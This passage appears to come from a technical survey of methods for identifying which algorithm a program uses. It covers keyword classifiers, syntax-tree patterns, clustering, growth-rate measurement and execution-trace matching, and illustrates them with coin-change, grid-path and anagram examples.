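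For some of these problems, the choice greatly affects running time on large graphs. Computing a determinant takes polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the graph's size. Enumeration takes at least one step for each structure it counts, and the number of structures grows exponentially on grid-shaped graphs.

Liu's classifier makes up to two passes over each program. The first pass blanks out all comments and strings and searches what is left for signs of each method:

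- For a determinant, the signs include names such as `det` and `Laplacian`, row elimination, and code that writes −1 into a matrix for each link.
- For dynamic programming, they include names such as `dp` and `memo`, caches, and loops that carry counts from one set of states to the next.
- For enumeration, they include recursive search functions, lists of used or visited points, and Python's `itertools` library, which can generate every combination of links.

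Many programs show signs of more than one method, so the classifier needs an order of priority. For spanning trees and other problems with a known determinant method, signs of a determinant take priority over signs of dynamic programming. For counting problems without such a method, signs of dynamic programming take priority. Signs of enumeration decide the label only when the program shows no signs of another method.

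The second pass runs only if the first finds nothing, typically because the model wrote out the elimination steps by hand with uninformative variable names. This pass does search the comments, but it skips any sentence with a word such as "unlike", "instead" or "cannot", since the model may be describing a method it did not use.

Liu checked the labels by hand on three samples of 60 programs. The classifier got 58 right on the sample used to design the rules and 55 on a second sample. All five errors in the second sample came from problems not used in the design, and Liu added rules to handle them. The final version then got all 60 right on a third, fresh sample. That is a strong result, but a classifier with a true error rate of 5% would get all 60 right about one time in twenty. The 55 out of 60 is a better guide to accuracy on new problems.

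An earlier version of the classifier searched for keywords everywhere, including the comments, and mislabelled 11 of the 60 programs in the third sample. It labelled some plain enumeration programs as dynamic programming. It labelled some dynamic programs as determinants because a comment mentioned Kasteleyn's method, which uses a determinant to count perfect matchings (ways of pairing off all the points along links) in graphs without crossing links.

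Liu describes "a recurring pattern" in which a program names a polynomial-time method and then uses enumeration or a memoised search over sets of points. In one experiment, the prompt told the model to start each program with two comments, one classifying the problem's difficulty and one naming the method, and to use a polynomial-time algebraic method if there was one. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly classified perfect matchings as a polynomial-time problem in 98% of its programs, but on grids of 3×4 to 6×6 points, only 8 of its 50 programs computed a determinant. The classification was correct for the problem, but anyone who used it to label the program's route would usually have been wrong.

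The labels also show that the route depends on input size. When the same model wrote programs to count all matchings, including those that leave points unpaired, none of its 6 programs for 3×3 grids used dynamic programming, compared with 4 of 10 for 4×4 grids and all 10 for 5×6 grids. Enumeration is fast enough on the small grids, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the switch.

Liu's classifier has two weaknesses that matter for other studies. It relies partly on variable names, so it would treat a variable called `dp` in the greedy coin program as a sign of dynamic programming. It also labels a program as enumeration if it finds no signs, whereas Narula and colleagues would label it unknown. If models often used a method that nobody foresaw, Liu's classifier could label those programs as enumeration, and researchers would not notice the new method.

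### Search patterns for particular algorithms

Software engineers have the related problem of finding out which algorithms a large codebase contains. *Exploring the Effectiveness of Abstract Syntax Tree Patterns for Algorithm Recognition* (Neumüller, Straub and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for this. The user describes part of a syntax tree, and the tool finds every piece of code that matches it instead of adding up points.

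A pattern for the coin table could match a loop with a second loop anywhere inside it, where the inner loop contains an assignment that sets one entry of an array using another entry of the same array. A placeholder stands for the array's name and must match the same name in both places, so the programmer can call the array `dp`, `best` or `x`. Wildcards let the tool skip unrelated statements, such as lines that print progress messages. Alternatives let one pattern match several kinds of loop, and a pattern can allow statements to appear in any order.

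Neumüller and colleagues wrote patterns for six algorithms, using at most three reference programs from the web for each. They tested the patterns on BigCloneEval, a collection of Java code in which human judges have confirmed which methods (Java's term for functions) implement certain tasks. For comparison, they showed each method to Code Llama, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and asked whether the method implemented the algorithm. The prompt included one positive and one negative example.

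In the table, precision is the share of reported matches that are correct, and recall is the share of true implementations found.

| Algorithm | Methods searched | Patterns: precision / recall | Patterns: time | Code Llama: precision / recall | Code Llama: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime factors | 1,302 | 0.78 / 0.86 | 4 s | 0.10 / 0.95 | 6 min |
| Greatest common divisor | 2,024 | 0.35 / 0.61 | 41 s | 0.25 / 0.87 | 12 min |
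| Fibonacci | 3,608 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 5 s | 0.72 / 0.99 | 24 min |
| Palindrome check | 3,735 | 0.99 / 0.94 | 6 s | 0.33 / 0.99 | 38 min |
| Bubble sort | 23,454 | 0.79 / 0.97 | 37 s | 0.07 / 0.97 | 1 h 58 min |
| Binary search | 57,890 | 0.68 / 0.23 | 11 min | 0.04 / 0.98 | 4 h 19 min |

The true precision may be higher than these figures, because the judges did not check every method and an unlabelled match counts as an error. The patterns averaged 0.74 on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and Code Llama averaged 0.35.

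The perfect result for Fibonacci is less impressive because the benchmark contains only very similar recursive versions. The pattern also covers only recursion, so it would miss a program that fills a table. Binary search code is more varied, and the binary search pattern missed 311 of 403 implementations, probably because the researchers based it on just two reference programs and overlooked a common variant. It also took a long time to run because a few very long methods had many variables, and the tool had to try a huge number of ways to match them to placeholders.

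Code Llama found nearly all the relevant methods but also reported thousands that had nothing to do with the algorithm. Current models are far stronger, so its low precision is weak evidence of how they would perform. The task also differs from labelling routes, where every program is an attempt at the same known problem and the difficulty is telling apart four or five algorithm families that may look alike.

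The two approaches have different strengths, so it makes sense to combine them. Rules can label the clear cases, and a language model can label the programs that the rules leave as unknown. In the binary search test, Code Llama took about 0.27 seconds per method on a high-end graphics processor. At that speed, labelling all the programs that Narula and colleagues collected would take about three and a half hours, while labelling the 5.2% with unknown labels would take about 11 minutes. A stronger model would cost more per program, so the saving would be larger. The programs left for the model are the difficult ones, so its accuracy has to be checked on a sample of those rather than on typical programs.

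### Grouping programs without a list of families

Rules and patterns both require a list of families. If nobody knows in advance how a problem can be solved, a researcher can cluster the programs by similarity and read a few from each group to see what they have in common. The comparison can use several features of each program, such as the shape of its syntax tree, its data structures and the functions it calls.

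The result depends heavily on which features go into the comparison. A common measure of similarity divides the number of features that two programs share by the number that appear in either. Three coin programs might have these features:

| Program | Features |
|---|---|
| Greedy, by subtraction | Loop, maximum, subtraction, running count |
| Greedy, by division | Loop, sorting, division, remainder, running count |
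| Bottom-up table | Loop, nested loop, array, subtraction, minimum |

The two greedy programs share two features out of seven, a similarity of 0.29. But the first greedy program and the table also share two out of seven, so these scores are no reason to group the greedy programs together. Adding the feature "replaces the remaining amount with a smaller one" raises the greedy programs' similarity to 3/8 (0.38) and lowers the similarity between the first greedy program and the table to 2/8 (0.25). That separates the routes correctly, but only someone who already knows what makes a program greedy would think of adding it.

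Clone detectors, which find copied or near-identical code, have the same difficulty. Neumüller and colleagues tested four of them on pairs of programs that implement the same algorithm. The best one had an average recall of 0.20, compared with 0.62 for the search patterns. The patterns' advantage was especially large for pairs that do the same job with added, changed or entirely different statements. A researcher who grouped programs with a clone detector would split one route into many groups and overestimate how many algorithms the models use.

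Similarity measures can also mistakenly group programs that use different algorithms. The coin table that considers every coin uses dynamic programming and the one that considers only the largest is greedy, but they differ in only a line or two, so most measures would group them together.

There is also no correct number of groups. A strict similarity threshold separates programs that differ only in style, while a loose one merges different algorithms. Grouping is therefore more useful for finding families than for counting them. It works well on programs that a classifier has left as unknown, where a large group may share a method missing from the list. The researcher can then write a rule for that method and relabel all the programs.

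### Library calls, changes of style and unused code

The name of a library function may or may not identify the algorithm. A call to `numpy.linalg.det` shows that the program computes a determinant, even though the calculation is elsewhere. A call to a general function such as `shortest_path` shows only which problem the program solves, so the classifier needs the library's documentation or a separate family for library calls. In the expression task, many programs passed the whole expression to Python's `eval`, which runs text as code. Narula and colleagues put these programs in a separate family because the model had written no method for parsing the expression.

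The same route can be coded in many ways. A programmer can write a loop with `for` or `while`, put the table update in a helper function, or store the table in a dictionary. To test whether these choices affect a classifier, a researcher can take programs with known labels and rewrite them without changing the algorithm, for example by renaming every variable, swapping one kind of loop for another, or adding an unused function. If the classifier then assigns a different label, it was relying on style. This test matters most when comparing models, because each model has its own coding style, and a classifier that relies on style will report differences in style as differences in algorithm.

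Unused code is harder to deal with. Models sometimes include a second solution for comparison, or leave an abandoned attempt in the file. The classifier can ignore any function that the main one never calls, either directly or through other functions. That does not help when the program chooses between two methods as it runs:

```python
def fewest(coins, amount):
    if all(b % a == 0 for a, b in zip(coins, coins[1:])):
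        return greedy(coins, amount)
    return table(coins, amount)
```

This program uses the greedy method if each coin is a multiple of the one before it, which guarantees a correct answer, and otherwise fills a table. It is greedy with coins worth 1, 5, 10 and 50, but fills a table with 1, 5, 10 and 25, because 25 is not a multiple of 10. The syntax tree contains both functions and either can run, so the label depends on the input as well as the program's structure. The simplest way to find out which function an input leads to is to run the program.

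## Labelling the route from how running time grows

A program's *growth class* describes how its running time or memory rises with the size of its input, for example linearly, quadratically or exponentially. Algorithm families often differ in growth class, so running a program on larger and larger inputs can help a researcher work out which route it takes. Variable names, comments and unused code don't affect the result.

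### Counting paths through a grid

Take a grid of n by n squares and count the paths along its lines from the top left corner to the bottom right, moving only right or down. A 2-by-2 grid has six. If P(i, j) is the number of paths across a grid of i by j squares, then

P(i, j) = P(i − 1, j) + P(i, j − 1)

because the first step leaves a grid that is either one square shorter or one square narrower. P is 1 when either side is 0.

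Plain recursion turns this rule into a function that calls itself twice and stores nothing. It builds the whole answer by adding up 1s. A 10-by-10 grid has 184,756 paths, so the program makes 184,756 calls that return 1 and another 184,755 that add two results, or 369,511 in total. A table computes each of the 100 values once, with one addition each. The binomial formula skips the smaller grids and multiplies n fractions:

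P(n, n) = (n + 1)/1 × (n + 2)/2 × … × 2n/n

| Method | Work at n = 10 | Work at n = 12 | Increase | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recursion | 369,511 calls | 5,408,311 calls | 14.6 times | Exponential |
| Table | 100 additions | 144 additions | 1.44 times | Quadratic |
| Binomial formula | About 10 multiplications | About 12 multiplications | 1.2 times | Linear |

The grid's side grows by a factor of 1.2 here, so the formula's work grows by 1.2 and the table's by 1.2². Fitting a power of n to the recursion's increase gives an exponent of almost 15, while the same calculation between n = 5 and n = 10 gives about 9.5. A rising exponent is a sign of exponential growth, and here each increase of 1 in n multiplies the number of calls by a little less than 4.

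The usual experiment is to double n. Going from 10 to 20 doubles the formula's work and quadruples the table's. Plain recursion would need about 276 billion calls at n = 20, so the researcher has to raise n in steps of one or two and stop each run after a set time.

### From measurements to a growth class

The first step is to choose a measure of input size, because a bad choice can distort the measured growth. Goldsmith, Aiken and Wilkerson give an example in *Empirical Computational Complexity*, where they describe trend-prof, an early tool for measuring growth. They tested it on selection sort, which makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons to sort n numbers. With the size of the input file as n, the tool reported growth of n^1.78. Their longer lists contained larger numbers, which take more digits to write, so the files grew faster than the lists. With the number of items as n, the fitted curve was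 0.45n^2.02, and with longer lists it was n²/2.

The next step is to vary each parameter alone, then several together. *Inferring Empirical Sound Resource Bounds via Symbolic Execution and Linear Programming* (Frontull, Meitinger and Moser, 2026) uses the example of a program that multiplies every number in one list by every number in another. For lists of lengths M and L, it takes M + ML steps. Doubling either length alone roughly doubles the work, and doubling both roughly quadruples it, which shows that the work grows with the product of the lengths. If the program went through one list and then the other, doubling both lengths would only double the work.

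The input sizes should cover a wide range. *ShadowProbe* (2026), a paper on detecting programs with dangerously slow worst cases, gives five data points as the minimum for distinguishing low-order, polynomial and exponential growth. Trend-prof does not show a model based on fewer than ten data points.

A simple way to fit the results is to plot the logarithm of the work against the logarithm of the input size. If the work is a·n^b, the points lie on a straight line with slope b. *SwiftSolve* (2025), a system that writes contest programs and checks their efficiency, labels a slope below 0.5 as constant, below 1.5 as linear and below 2.5 as quadratic. It treats the result as ambiguous if the slope is close to one of these boundaries, the line fits poorly, or the largest input is less than ten times the smallest. In those cases, a language model chooses the label.

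Another check starts from a suspected growth class. The researcher measures the work at the smallest size, projects it to larger sizes, and divides each projection by the work measured at that size. According to *Algorithmics for Graphical Separation Criteria* (2026), which uses this method, the ratio stays flat if the class is right, falls if the work grows faster than projected, and rises if it grows more slowly. The grid table takes 100, 400 and 1,600 additions for n = 10, 20 and 40. If we suspect linear growth, the projections are 100, 200 and 400, and the ratios fall from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. A quadratic projection gives a ratio of 1 at all three sizes, and a cubic projection gives ratios of 1, 2 and 4.

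A researcher can also fit several candidate curves and compare their errors, but this favors more flexible curves. The curve a + bn + cn² always fits at least as well as a + bn, even when the true growth is linear, because a small value of c can absorb some of the noise. The researcher should therefore choose the simpler curve unless the other one fits clearly better. *An empirical estimation for time and memory algorithm complexities* (Agenis-Nevers, Bokde and colleagues, 2019) presents GuessCompx, a tool that instead leaves out one measurement at a time, fits each of seven curves to the rest, and picks the curve that best predicts the omitted measurements.

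### When two routes grow at the same rate

Varying the amount in the coin problem does not separate the bottom-up table from greedy subtraction, because the running time of both programs grows linearly with the amount. With coins worth 1, 5, 10 and 25, the table considers four coins for every amount up to the target, so it takes about 4,000 inner steps for an amount of 1,000 and 8,000 for 2,000. Greedy subtraction takes away a 25 each time, so it needs 40 steps and 80 steps, about a hundredth as many.

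Changing the coins is more useful. The next table starts from an amount of 1,000 and varies one thing at a time. It includes two more greedy programs, one that looks through the whole list of coins before every subtraction and one that uses division. The table counts each program's main operation, which is considering a coin, subtracting or dividing.

| Program | Original coins | Amount doubled | Eight coins, largest still 25 | Four coins, largest now 50 |
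|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up table | 4,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Greedy, one coin value at a time | 40 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| Greedy, searches all coins each time | 160 | 320 | 320 | 80 |
| Greedy, by division | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

Doubling the number of coins doubles the table's work but adds only a quick check per extra coin to the first greedy program's. The largest coin has to stay the same, because raising it would also reduce the number of subtractions. The second greedy program also considers twice as many coins, so this test doesn't distinguish it from the table. Raising the largest coin to 50 does, because it halves the work of both greedy programs and leaves the table's unchanged.

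The division program belongs to the greedy family under the earlier rules, but its running time does not depend on the amount. Labelling by growth can therefore split one route into two, as well as merge different routes. The list of families should include every growth class each family can have.

These amounts are above the cap of 500 suggested earlier for the coin problem. Memoised recursion would crash on them under Python's default settings, so the researcher has to raise the recursion limit to measure how its running time grows.

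### Counting operations or timing them

Clock time is easy to measure, but it varies between runs and between machines. Trend-prof instead counts how often the program executes each basic block, a stretch of code with no branches. The counts are exact, and if the program makes no random choices, they are the same on every run. Counting also works for a greedy program that finishes in a few microseconds, which may be too short to time accurately. Frontull and colleagues let the user mark the operations to count, such as comparisons or recursive calls.

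Counting operations can mislead because a single operation can involve a lot of work. Chambon, Roziere and colleagues (2025), in *BigO(Bench)*, give the example of finding which totals a set of n numbers can make. A program can store the whole dynamic programming table in one very long integer, with one binary digit for each possible total, and update it with two operations per number, so the operation count grows linearly with n. But if the numbers add up to W, each update processes about W/64 machine words, so the running time is proportional to nW/64. A version that stores the table as an ordinary list takes about nW steps. Both programs use the same dynamic programming method and their running times grow in the same way, but their operation counts grow differently.

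In the grid problem, clock time is more misleading than the number of additions. P(n, n) has about 2n binary digits, so for very large n each addition takes longer and the table's running time grows faster than n², although the number of additions is still exactly n². Recording both measures is worthwhile when the researcher can instrument the program. If they grow at different rates, the researcher can look for a library call or long-number arithmetic that explains the difference.

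### BigO(Bench)

Chambon and colleagues measured how running time grows with input size in 1,190,250 correct, human-written Python solutions to 3,105 contest problems. They did this to build a benchmark that tests whether language models can predict a program's growth class and write programs in a requested class. The measuring tool is separate from the models being tested, and researchers can use it on any Python function.

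Contest programs read their input as text, so the tool must first identify which parts can grow. For each problem, a language model writes a short piece of code that splits the text into arguments, such as a number and a list. The tool then enlarges the arguments of an example input, separately and together, up to about 3,000 times the original size. It runs the program on each input in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage, and records the running time and peak memory.

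The tool repeats each measurement ten times and normally keeps the shortest time, since other activity on the computer can only slow a program down. It then fits the candidate curves by non-negative least squares, which minimizes the squared errors without allowing negative coefficients. This constraint prevents a curve from fitting noise by subtracting one large term from another. The tool picks the curve with the smallest error after a penalty for complexity, and combines the results for the different arguments into one label.

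A human reviewer checked 125 time labels and 125 memory labels. The tool was right on 84% of the time labels and 82% of the memory labels, though with samples of this size, either figure could plausibly be off by six or seven percentage points. Chambon and colleagues had removed programs with unstable results from these test sets, so accuracy over the full collection may be lower. Before that filtering, repeated runs gave consistent time labels in 91.9% of cases and consistent memory labels in 89.1%.

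The tool returns no label for some programs. For about 84% of the problems, it failed on fewer than 30% of the solutions, but for 4.5% of the problems, it failed on more than 90%. Causes included incorrect input-splitting code and unusual inputs such as triple-nested lists. Researchers comparing models should report these missing labels as they would "unknown" labels from a structural classifier.

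When Chambon and colleagues ran the tool three times on the same 12,800 model-written programs, any two runs agreed about 97% of the time. The runs disagreed most often over which of two arguments had a logarithmic factor. The next most common disagreements were over whether the running time was linear or n log n, with 114 cases, and whether it was linear or quadratic, with 69.

The labels depend heavily on the measurement settings. The first measurement includes Python's warm-up time, and keeping that measurement in the fit changed almost 40% of the labels. Another experiment compared two ways of saving computing time. A single measurement at each size, over the full range of sizes, reproduced 96.6% of the original labels. Ten measurements at each size, with inputs enlarged at most 32 times, took about the same computing time but reproduced only 44.4%. A researcher with limited computing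 time should therefore use larger inputs before adding repeats.

The tool deliberately exceeds the limits in the problem statement, and it may violate the statement's other guarantees as long as the program still runs. This is suitable for a benchmark about growth in general but risky for labelling routes. In topological sorting, for example, an enlarged input might contain a cycle. Kahn's algorithm would then stop early, because the tasks in the cycle never become available, and its running time would reflect the invalid input. A route study should use input generators written for each problem.

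### Why measured growth can mislead

Logarithmic factors are hard to detect. When n doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, linear work doubles and n log n work grows by a factor of 2.20. When n doubles from a million, the n log n factor is 2.10, so the difference per doubling shrinks as inputs grow. Trend-prof fitted a library sort, which should take about n log n comparisons, with the curve 1.5n^1.16. That exponent would count as linear under SwiftSolve's thresholds. The poor fit was visible in the errors, which formed a hump instead of scattering randomly. The curve also predicted 68 million comparisons for a list of four million items, but the sort made 43 million.

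With **small inputs**, fixed costs hide how running time grows. Agenis-Nevers and colleagues timed R's function for finding the largest number in a list, which has to look at every number. A linear trend became stable only for lists of more than 100 million numbers. In a short run, GuessCompx labelled a quadratic function, which computes all pairwise distances, as n log n. Over 100 trials per algorithm, its accuracy ranged from 99% for a cubic algorithm to 38% for one whose running time depended strongly on the data.

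Easy inputs can make a slow algorithm look fast. Many versions of Bellman–Ford stop once a full pass through the links changes nothing. Suppose 200 points form a chain of one-way links. If the program receives the links in order from the start, the first pass finds every distance and the second changes nothing, so the program makes 398 link checks. If it receives them in reverse order, each pass extends the known part of the chain by only one point, and the program makes 39,800 checks. A researcher who tested only chains in the first order would see linear growth and might mistake the program for breadth-first search.

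Random inputs may never include the worst case. Frontull and colleagues instead have their tool explore every path a program can take on inputs up to a small size, then fit an upper bound to the results. The bound is guaranteed for the inputs covered but not for larger ones. A researcher with a known list of algorithm families has an easier task, because they can construct an input that makes each one run slowly.

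**The Python interpreter** can change the growth class without changing the algorithm. Chambon and colleagues point out that removing the first item from a Python list shifts all the others. Breadth-first search on a graph with n points and m links therefore takes time proportional to n² + m if it uses a list as its queue, but n + m with a proper queue. They also give an example of the opposite effect, a loop that builds a long string one character at a time. Python can often extend the string in place, which makes the loop linear even though each addition seems to copy the whole string. Keeping a second reference to the string turns off this optimisation and makes the loop quadratic.

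### Predicting growth without running the program

Static analysis works out how a program's running time grows from its source code. No method can do this for every program, but many are simple enough. *SPEED*, an early static analyser, calculated bounds for code from Microsoft products and the C++ standard library. Chambon and colleagues note that it found precise bounds for more than half of the loops its developers met in practice. A static bound covers every input, which measurement cannot do, but the analysis may fail to find one. RaML, a more recent static analyser, failed or ran out of time on 10 of its own 39 benchmark programs. Frontull and colleagues' tool found bounds for all ten by running the programs symbolically.

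The tool's bound for a memoised Fibonacci program is quadratic, although memoisation normally needs only a linear number of steps. This is possibly because the program keeps its stored results in a list and searches it for each lookup. A researcher who expected linear growth from every memoised program might wrongly exclude this one.

Another approach is to train a classifier on labelled programs. Sikka, Satya and colleagues (2019), in *Learning based Methods for Code Runtime Complexity Prediction*, collected 932 Java programs in five growth classes. Their best classifier used 14 features of the source code and was right 74% of the time, compared with about 41% for always guessing "linear". The depth of nested loops was by far the most useful feature, averaging 66% accuracy on its own. Moudgalya, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *TASTY*, trained small language models instead. Their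 best model reached 92% on Java programs, but when trained on Java and tested on Python it scored only 24%, so it had probably learned patterns specific to the Java collection.

General-purpose language models can also predict how a program's running time grows. In Chambon and colleagues' benchmark, the best model gave the right time class for 64.2% of the programs, compared with 39.5% for always answering "linear". The models tested are from 2024 and 2025, and current ones probably do better.

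Predicted growth comes from the same loops and calls that a structural classifier uses, so measured growth provides more independent evidence for labelling a route. *AlgoSkill* (2026), a system for designing algorithms, estimates growth from a plan, fits a curve to the finished program's running times, and penalises the design if the two disagree. In a route study, such a disagreement could show that a program does not follow its own written plan, although a library call whose running time the estimate missed could have the same effect.

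### Which routes growth can rule out

In *Complexity-Based Code Embeddings*, Folea, Radu and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to identify algorithm types from growth. They ran 5,949 C++ programs on 50 inputs per problem and recorded nine measurements, including processor instructions, memory events and time. They then fitted a curve to each measurement and trained a classifier to predict labels such as "greedy", "brute force" and "dp" from the curves. The classifier's average F1 score was about 90%.

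That is weaker evidence than it seems, because the programs solve only 50 problems and the labels come from the problems' tags. A classifier could score well by recognising which problem a program solves. This may have happened here. "Graphs" and "shortest paths" have identical scores and 83 test programs each, and "binary search" and "divide and conquer" have identical scores and 31 programs each, as we would expect if each pair of tags belonged to the same few problems. The experiment does not show whether growth in running time can separate a greedy solution from a dynamic programming solution to the same problem.

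Growth in running time is more reliable for ruling out families of algorithms than for identifying them, especially when a program is too fast to belong to one. Plain recursion must make about 310 million calls on a 15-by-15 grid, however well the programmer writes it, so a program that finishes after a few hundred steps can't be using it. A single large input with a time limit can rule out slow families in the same way. Ruling out a family because the program is too slow is less safe, since a careless implementation can slow down any algorithm. For example, using a list as a queue slows down breadth-first search.

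The next table shows how well growth in running time can identify the algorithm chosen for each problem used so far, assuming careful implementations and inputs that make each algorithm do its full work.

| Problem | What growth can separate | What it leaves together |
|---|---|---|
| Grid paths | Plain recursion, tables and the formula | Tables and memoised recursion |
| Coins, varying only the amount | Greedy by division from the rest | Greedy by subtraction, tables, memoised recursion and breadth-first search |
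| Shortest paths | Bellman–Ford from the rest | Breadth-first search and Dijkstra, which differ by a logarithmic factor |
| Maximum subarray | Trying all start and end points from the rest | Kadane, prefix sums and, in practice, divide and conquer |
| Counting spanning trees | The determinant from the rest | Listing sets of links and deletion–contraction |
| Topological sorting | Nothing | Kahn's algorithm and depth-first search |

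Memory use can separate a few more routes. A program that fills the whole grid table stores n² values, while one that keeps only the current row stores n, although both make n² additions. But memory use does not separate the full table from memoised recursion, because both store every value.

More precise timing would not separate algorithms that share a growth class. Kahn's algorithm and depth-first search, for example, both handle each task and each link once, so any difference in their speed comes from constant factors. Those factors depend on coding style and on the libraries a program uses. Chambon and colleagues note that moving a calculation into NumPy can change its speed more than tenfold without changing its growth class. To tell such programs apart, a researcher has to look at the intermediate values they compute.

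## Labelling the route from what the program computes as it runs

Suppose task A must come before task B, and B before C. Kahn's algorithm records the tasks in the order A, B, C, while depth-first search records them as C, B, A and then reverses the list. Because the two programs record the tasks in opposite orders, an execution trace can distinguish them, even though growth in running time can't.

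### Recording a run

Instrumentation means adding code to a program that records what happens as it runs. A common technique, which Wang, Singh and Su (2017), in *Dynamic Neural Program Embeddings for Program Repair*, describe, is to go through the syntax tree and insert a print statement after every statement that changes a variable. In the bottom-up coin program shown earlier, one such line goes directly after the table update:

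```python
                best[a] = min(best[a], best[a - c] + 1)
                print("stored", a, best[a])
```

With coins worth 1, 3 and 4 and an amount of 6, the program prints 13 lines, because it rewrites an entry each time it tries another coin. For the amount 4, it prints 2, 2 and 1.

Python can also produce a trace without any change to the program. The interpreter can run a function the researcher supplies at every call, line and return, and that function can look up the current values of the variables. The most useful things to record for labelling routes are assignments, function calls with their arguments and results, and reads and writes of containers such as lists, dictionaries and queues. From these, the researcher can work out the order in which the program first solves each subproblem.

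Wang and colleagues show why values are worth recording as well as statements. They compare a bubble sort and an insertion sort whose code differs only in their loops' limits and directions. On the list 8, 5, 1, 4, 3, both programs make eight swaps using the same two assignments, so they execute the same sequence of assignments. The list is the same in both programs after two swaps (5, 1, 8, 4, 3) but differs after the third. Bubble sort keeps moving the 8 right, giving 5, 1, 4, 8, 3, while insertion sort moves the 1 left, giving 1, 5, 8, 4, 3.

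### The coin problem, amount by amount

The same approach separates the bottom-up table from breadth-first search on the coin problem, where both take time proportional to the amount. With coins worth 1, 3 and 4 and an amount of 6, the table solves the amounts in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. The search starts from 0 and first reaches 1, 3 and 4, the amounts that one coin can make. Adding a coin to 1 then gives the new amounts 2 and 5, and adding the 3 coin to 3 gives 6. The search therefore reaches the amounts in the order 1, 3, 4, 2, 5, 6.

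The exact order depends on details such as the order of the coins, so a search that tries the largest coin first begins with 4, 3, 1. A better test records how many coins each amount needs, in the order the program reaches the amounts. The search gives 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, and these numbers never go down, whatever the order of the coins. The table gives 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 2.

Whether the traces differ also depends on the input. With coins worth 1, 5, 10 and 25 and an amount of 4, only the 1 coin fits, so both programs go through 1, 2, 3, 4 and their traces look the same.

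The choice of which event to record also matters. The next table compares the order in which four programs first store a result for each amount with the order in which they take up each amount. A program takes up an amount when it becomes the current value in the outer loop, the argument of a call, or the next item from the queue. One of the programs fills a table by working forward. It takes each amount in turn and updates the amounts that are one coin larger, instead of looking back from each amount to smaller ones.

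| Program | First stored | Taken up |
|---|---|---|
| Table, looking back | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Table, working forward | 1, 3, 4, 2, 5, 6 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Memoised recursion, 1 coin first | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Breadth-first search | 1, 3, 4, 2, 5, 6 | 0, 1, 3, 4, 2, 5, 6 |

A researcher who recorded only the first stores would group the forward table with breadth-first search. Recording the order in which the programs process amounts avoids this error, because both tables go up one step at a time, while the search jumps from 1 to 3.

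The order of calls also separates memoised recursion from the ordinary table. These two families have similar structure, and Narula and colleagues' classifier tended to confuse such families. Both store their results in the same order, because every amount depends on the amount one smaller. The recursion therefore has to finish 1 before 2, 2 before 3, and so on, even if it tries the coins in a different order. A researcher can use the order of calls to label them as two families, or use the storing order to group them as one dynamic programming family, which risks misplacing forward tables.

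### Key values and trace embedding

Gulwani, Radiček and Zuleger (2014) turned this idea into a general method in *Feedback Generation for Performance Problems in Introductory Programming Assignments*. They wanted to give students automatic advice on correct but slow C# programs, and the right advice depends on the algorithm, which they call the strategy.

Their main example is testing whether two words are anagrams, meaning that rearranging the letters of one gives the other. They discuss nine quadratic-time student programs that use three strategies between them. The table shows what each strategy computes for the words "aba" and "baa".

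| Strategy | What the program does | Typical intermediate values |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Takes each letter of one word and counts it in both | 2 and 2 for a, 1 and 1 for b, 2 and 2 for a |
| Sorting | Sorts both words and compares them | aab |
| Removing | Deletes each letter of one word from the other | ba, then a, then nothing |

This example shows why they rejected two simpler approaches. Profiling, which measures running time, can't tell the three strategies apart because their running times are in the same growth class. Matching patterns in the code fails because programs with the same strategy can look very different. For example, the three sorting programs use binary insertion, bubble sort, and a library function.

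Programs that use the same strategy all compute certain intermediate values, called *key values*, when given the same input. A teacher specifies a strategy by adding an `observe` statement to a sample program wherever it computes a key value. An `observeFun` statement records a call to a library function and, optionally, its arguments. The tool runs this specification and the student's program on the same inputs. It records only the observed values from the specification, but every assignment and library call from the student's program.

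The student's program matches if its trace contains the specification's trace. Gulwani and colleagues call this condition trace embedding. Write the specification's trace as (p₁, v₁), …, (pₙ, vₙ), where each p is a place in the code and each v is the value observed there. Write the student's trace as (q₁, w₁), …, (qₘ, wₘ). The program matches if there is a mapping π from places in the specification to different places in the program, and a list of positions k₁ < k₂ < … < kₙ, such that for every i

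q at position kᵢ = π(pᵢ) and w at position kᵢ = vᵢ

For a program to match a specification, the same values must appear in the same order, and all the values from one place in the specification must come from one place in the program. The same mapping must also work for every test input, which makes accidental matches less likely, because a variable that happens to take the right values on one input would have to do so on the others too.

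For the coin problem, a specification of dynamic programming could use the finished table entries as its key values: 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 2. The instrumented program above stores 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 2, 2, which contains the six key values in the right order, so it matches. Memoised recursion stores exactly the six key values and also matches. Breadth-first search stores 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, which has no 1 after the first 2, so it does not match.

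#### Partial and full matching

Allowing extra values between the key values is called partial matching, and it can match a program that uses a different algorithm. Suppose a specification of the greedy method uses the amounts left after each coin as its key values. For 68 with coins worth 1, 5, 10 and 25, these are 43, 18, 8, 3, 2, 1, 0. A memoised recursion that tries the 1 coin first will call itself with 67, 66, 65 and so on down to 0. That sequence contains all seven key values in order, so the recursion would match the greedy specification.

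Full matching does not allow extra values at the matched places, so it rejects the recursion. It also requires the loops and library calls in the student's program to have counterparts in the specification. Gulwani and colleagues use partial matching for slow strategies, where finding the source of the slowness is enough, and full matching for efficient ones, where the program must not also do slow work. A `cover` statement lets the teacher permit certain extra loops and calls. In a route study, every family needs protection from accidental matches, so full matching looks like the safer default.

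However, full matching would also reject greedy programs that use division. For 68, such a program computes the remainders 18, 8, 3 and 0, but never 43. To allow for these variations, a specification can include a yes-or-no variable that switches between versions. The tool tries both settings and accepts a program that matches either one. In the anagram problem, one variable determines which of the two words the main loop goes through. Another allows for a library function that splits a word at every occurrence of a letter. This produces one more piece than there are occurrences, so programs that use it compute 3 where others compute 2. With n variables there are 2ⁿ versions to try, but no specification in the study needed more than three variables.

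Teachers can also define when two values count as equal. Some programs that use the removing strategy overwrite a used letter with "#" and others with a space, so the specification compares only the remaining letters.

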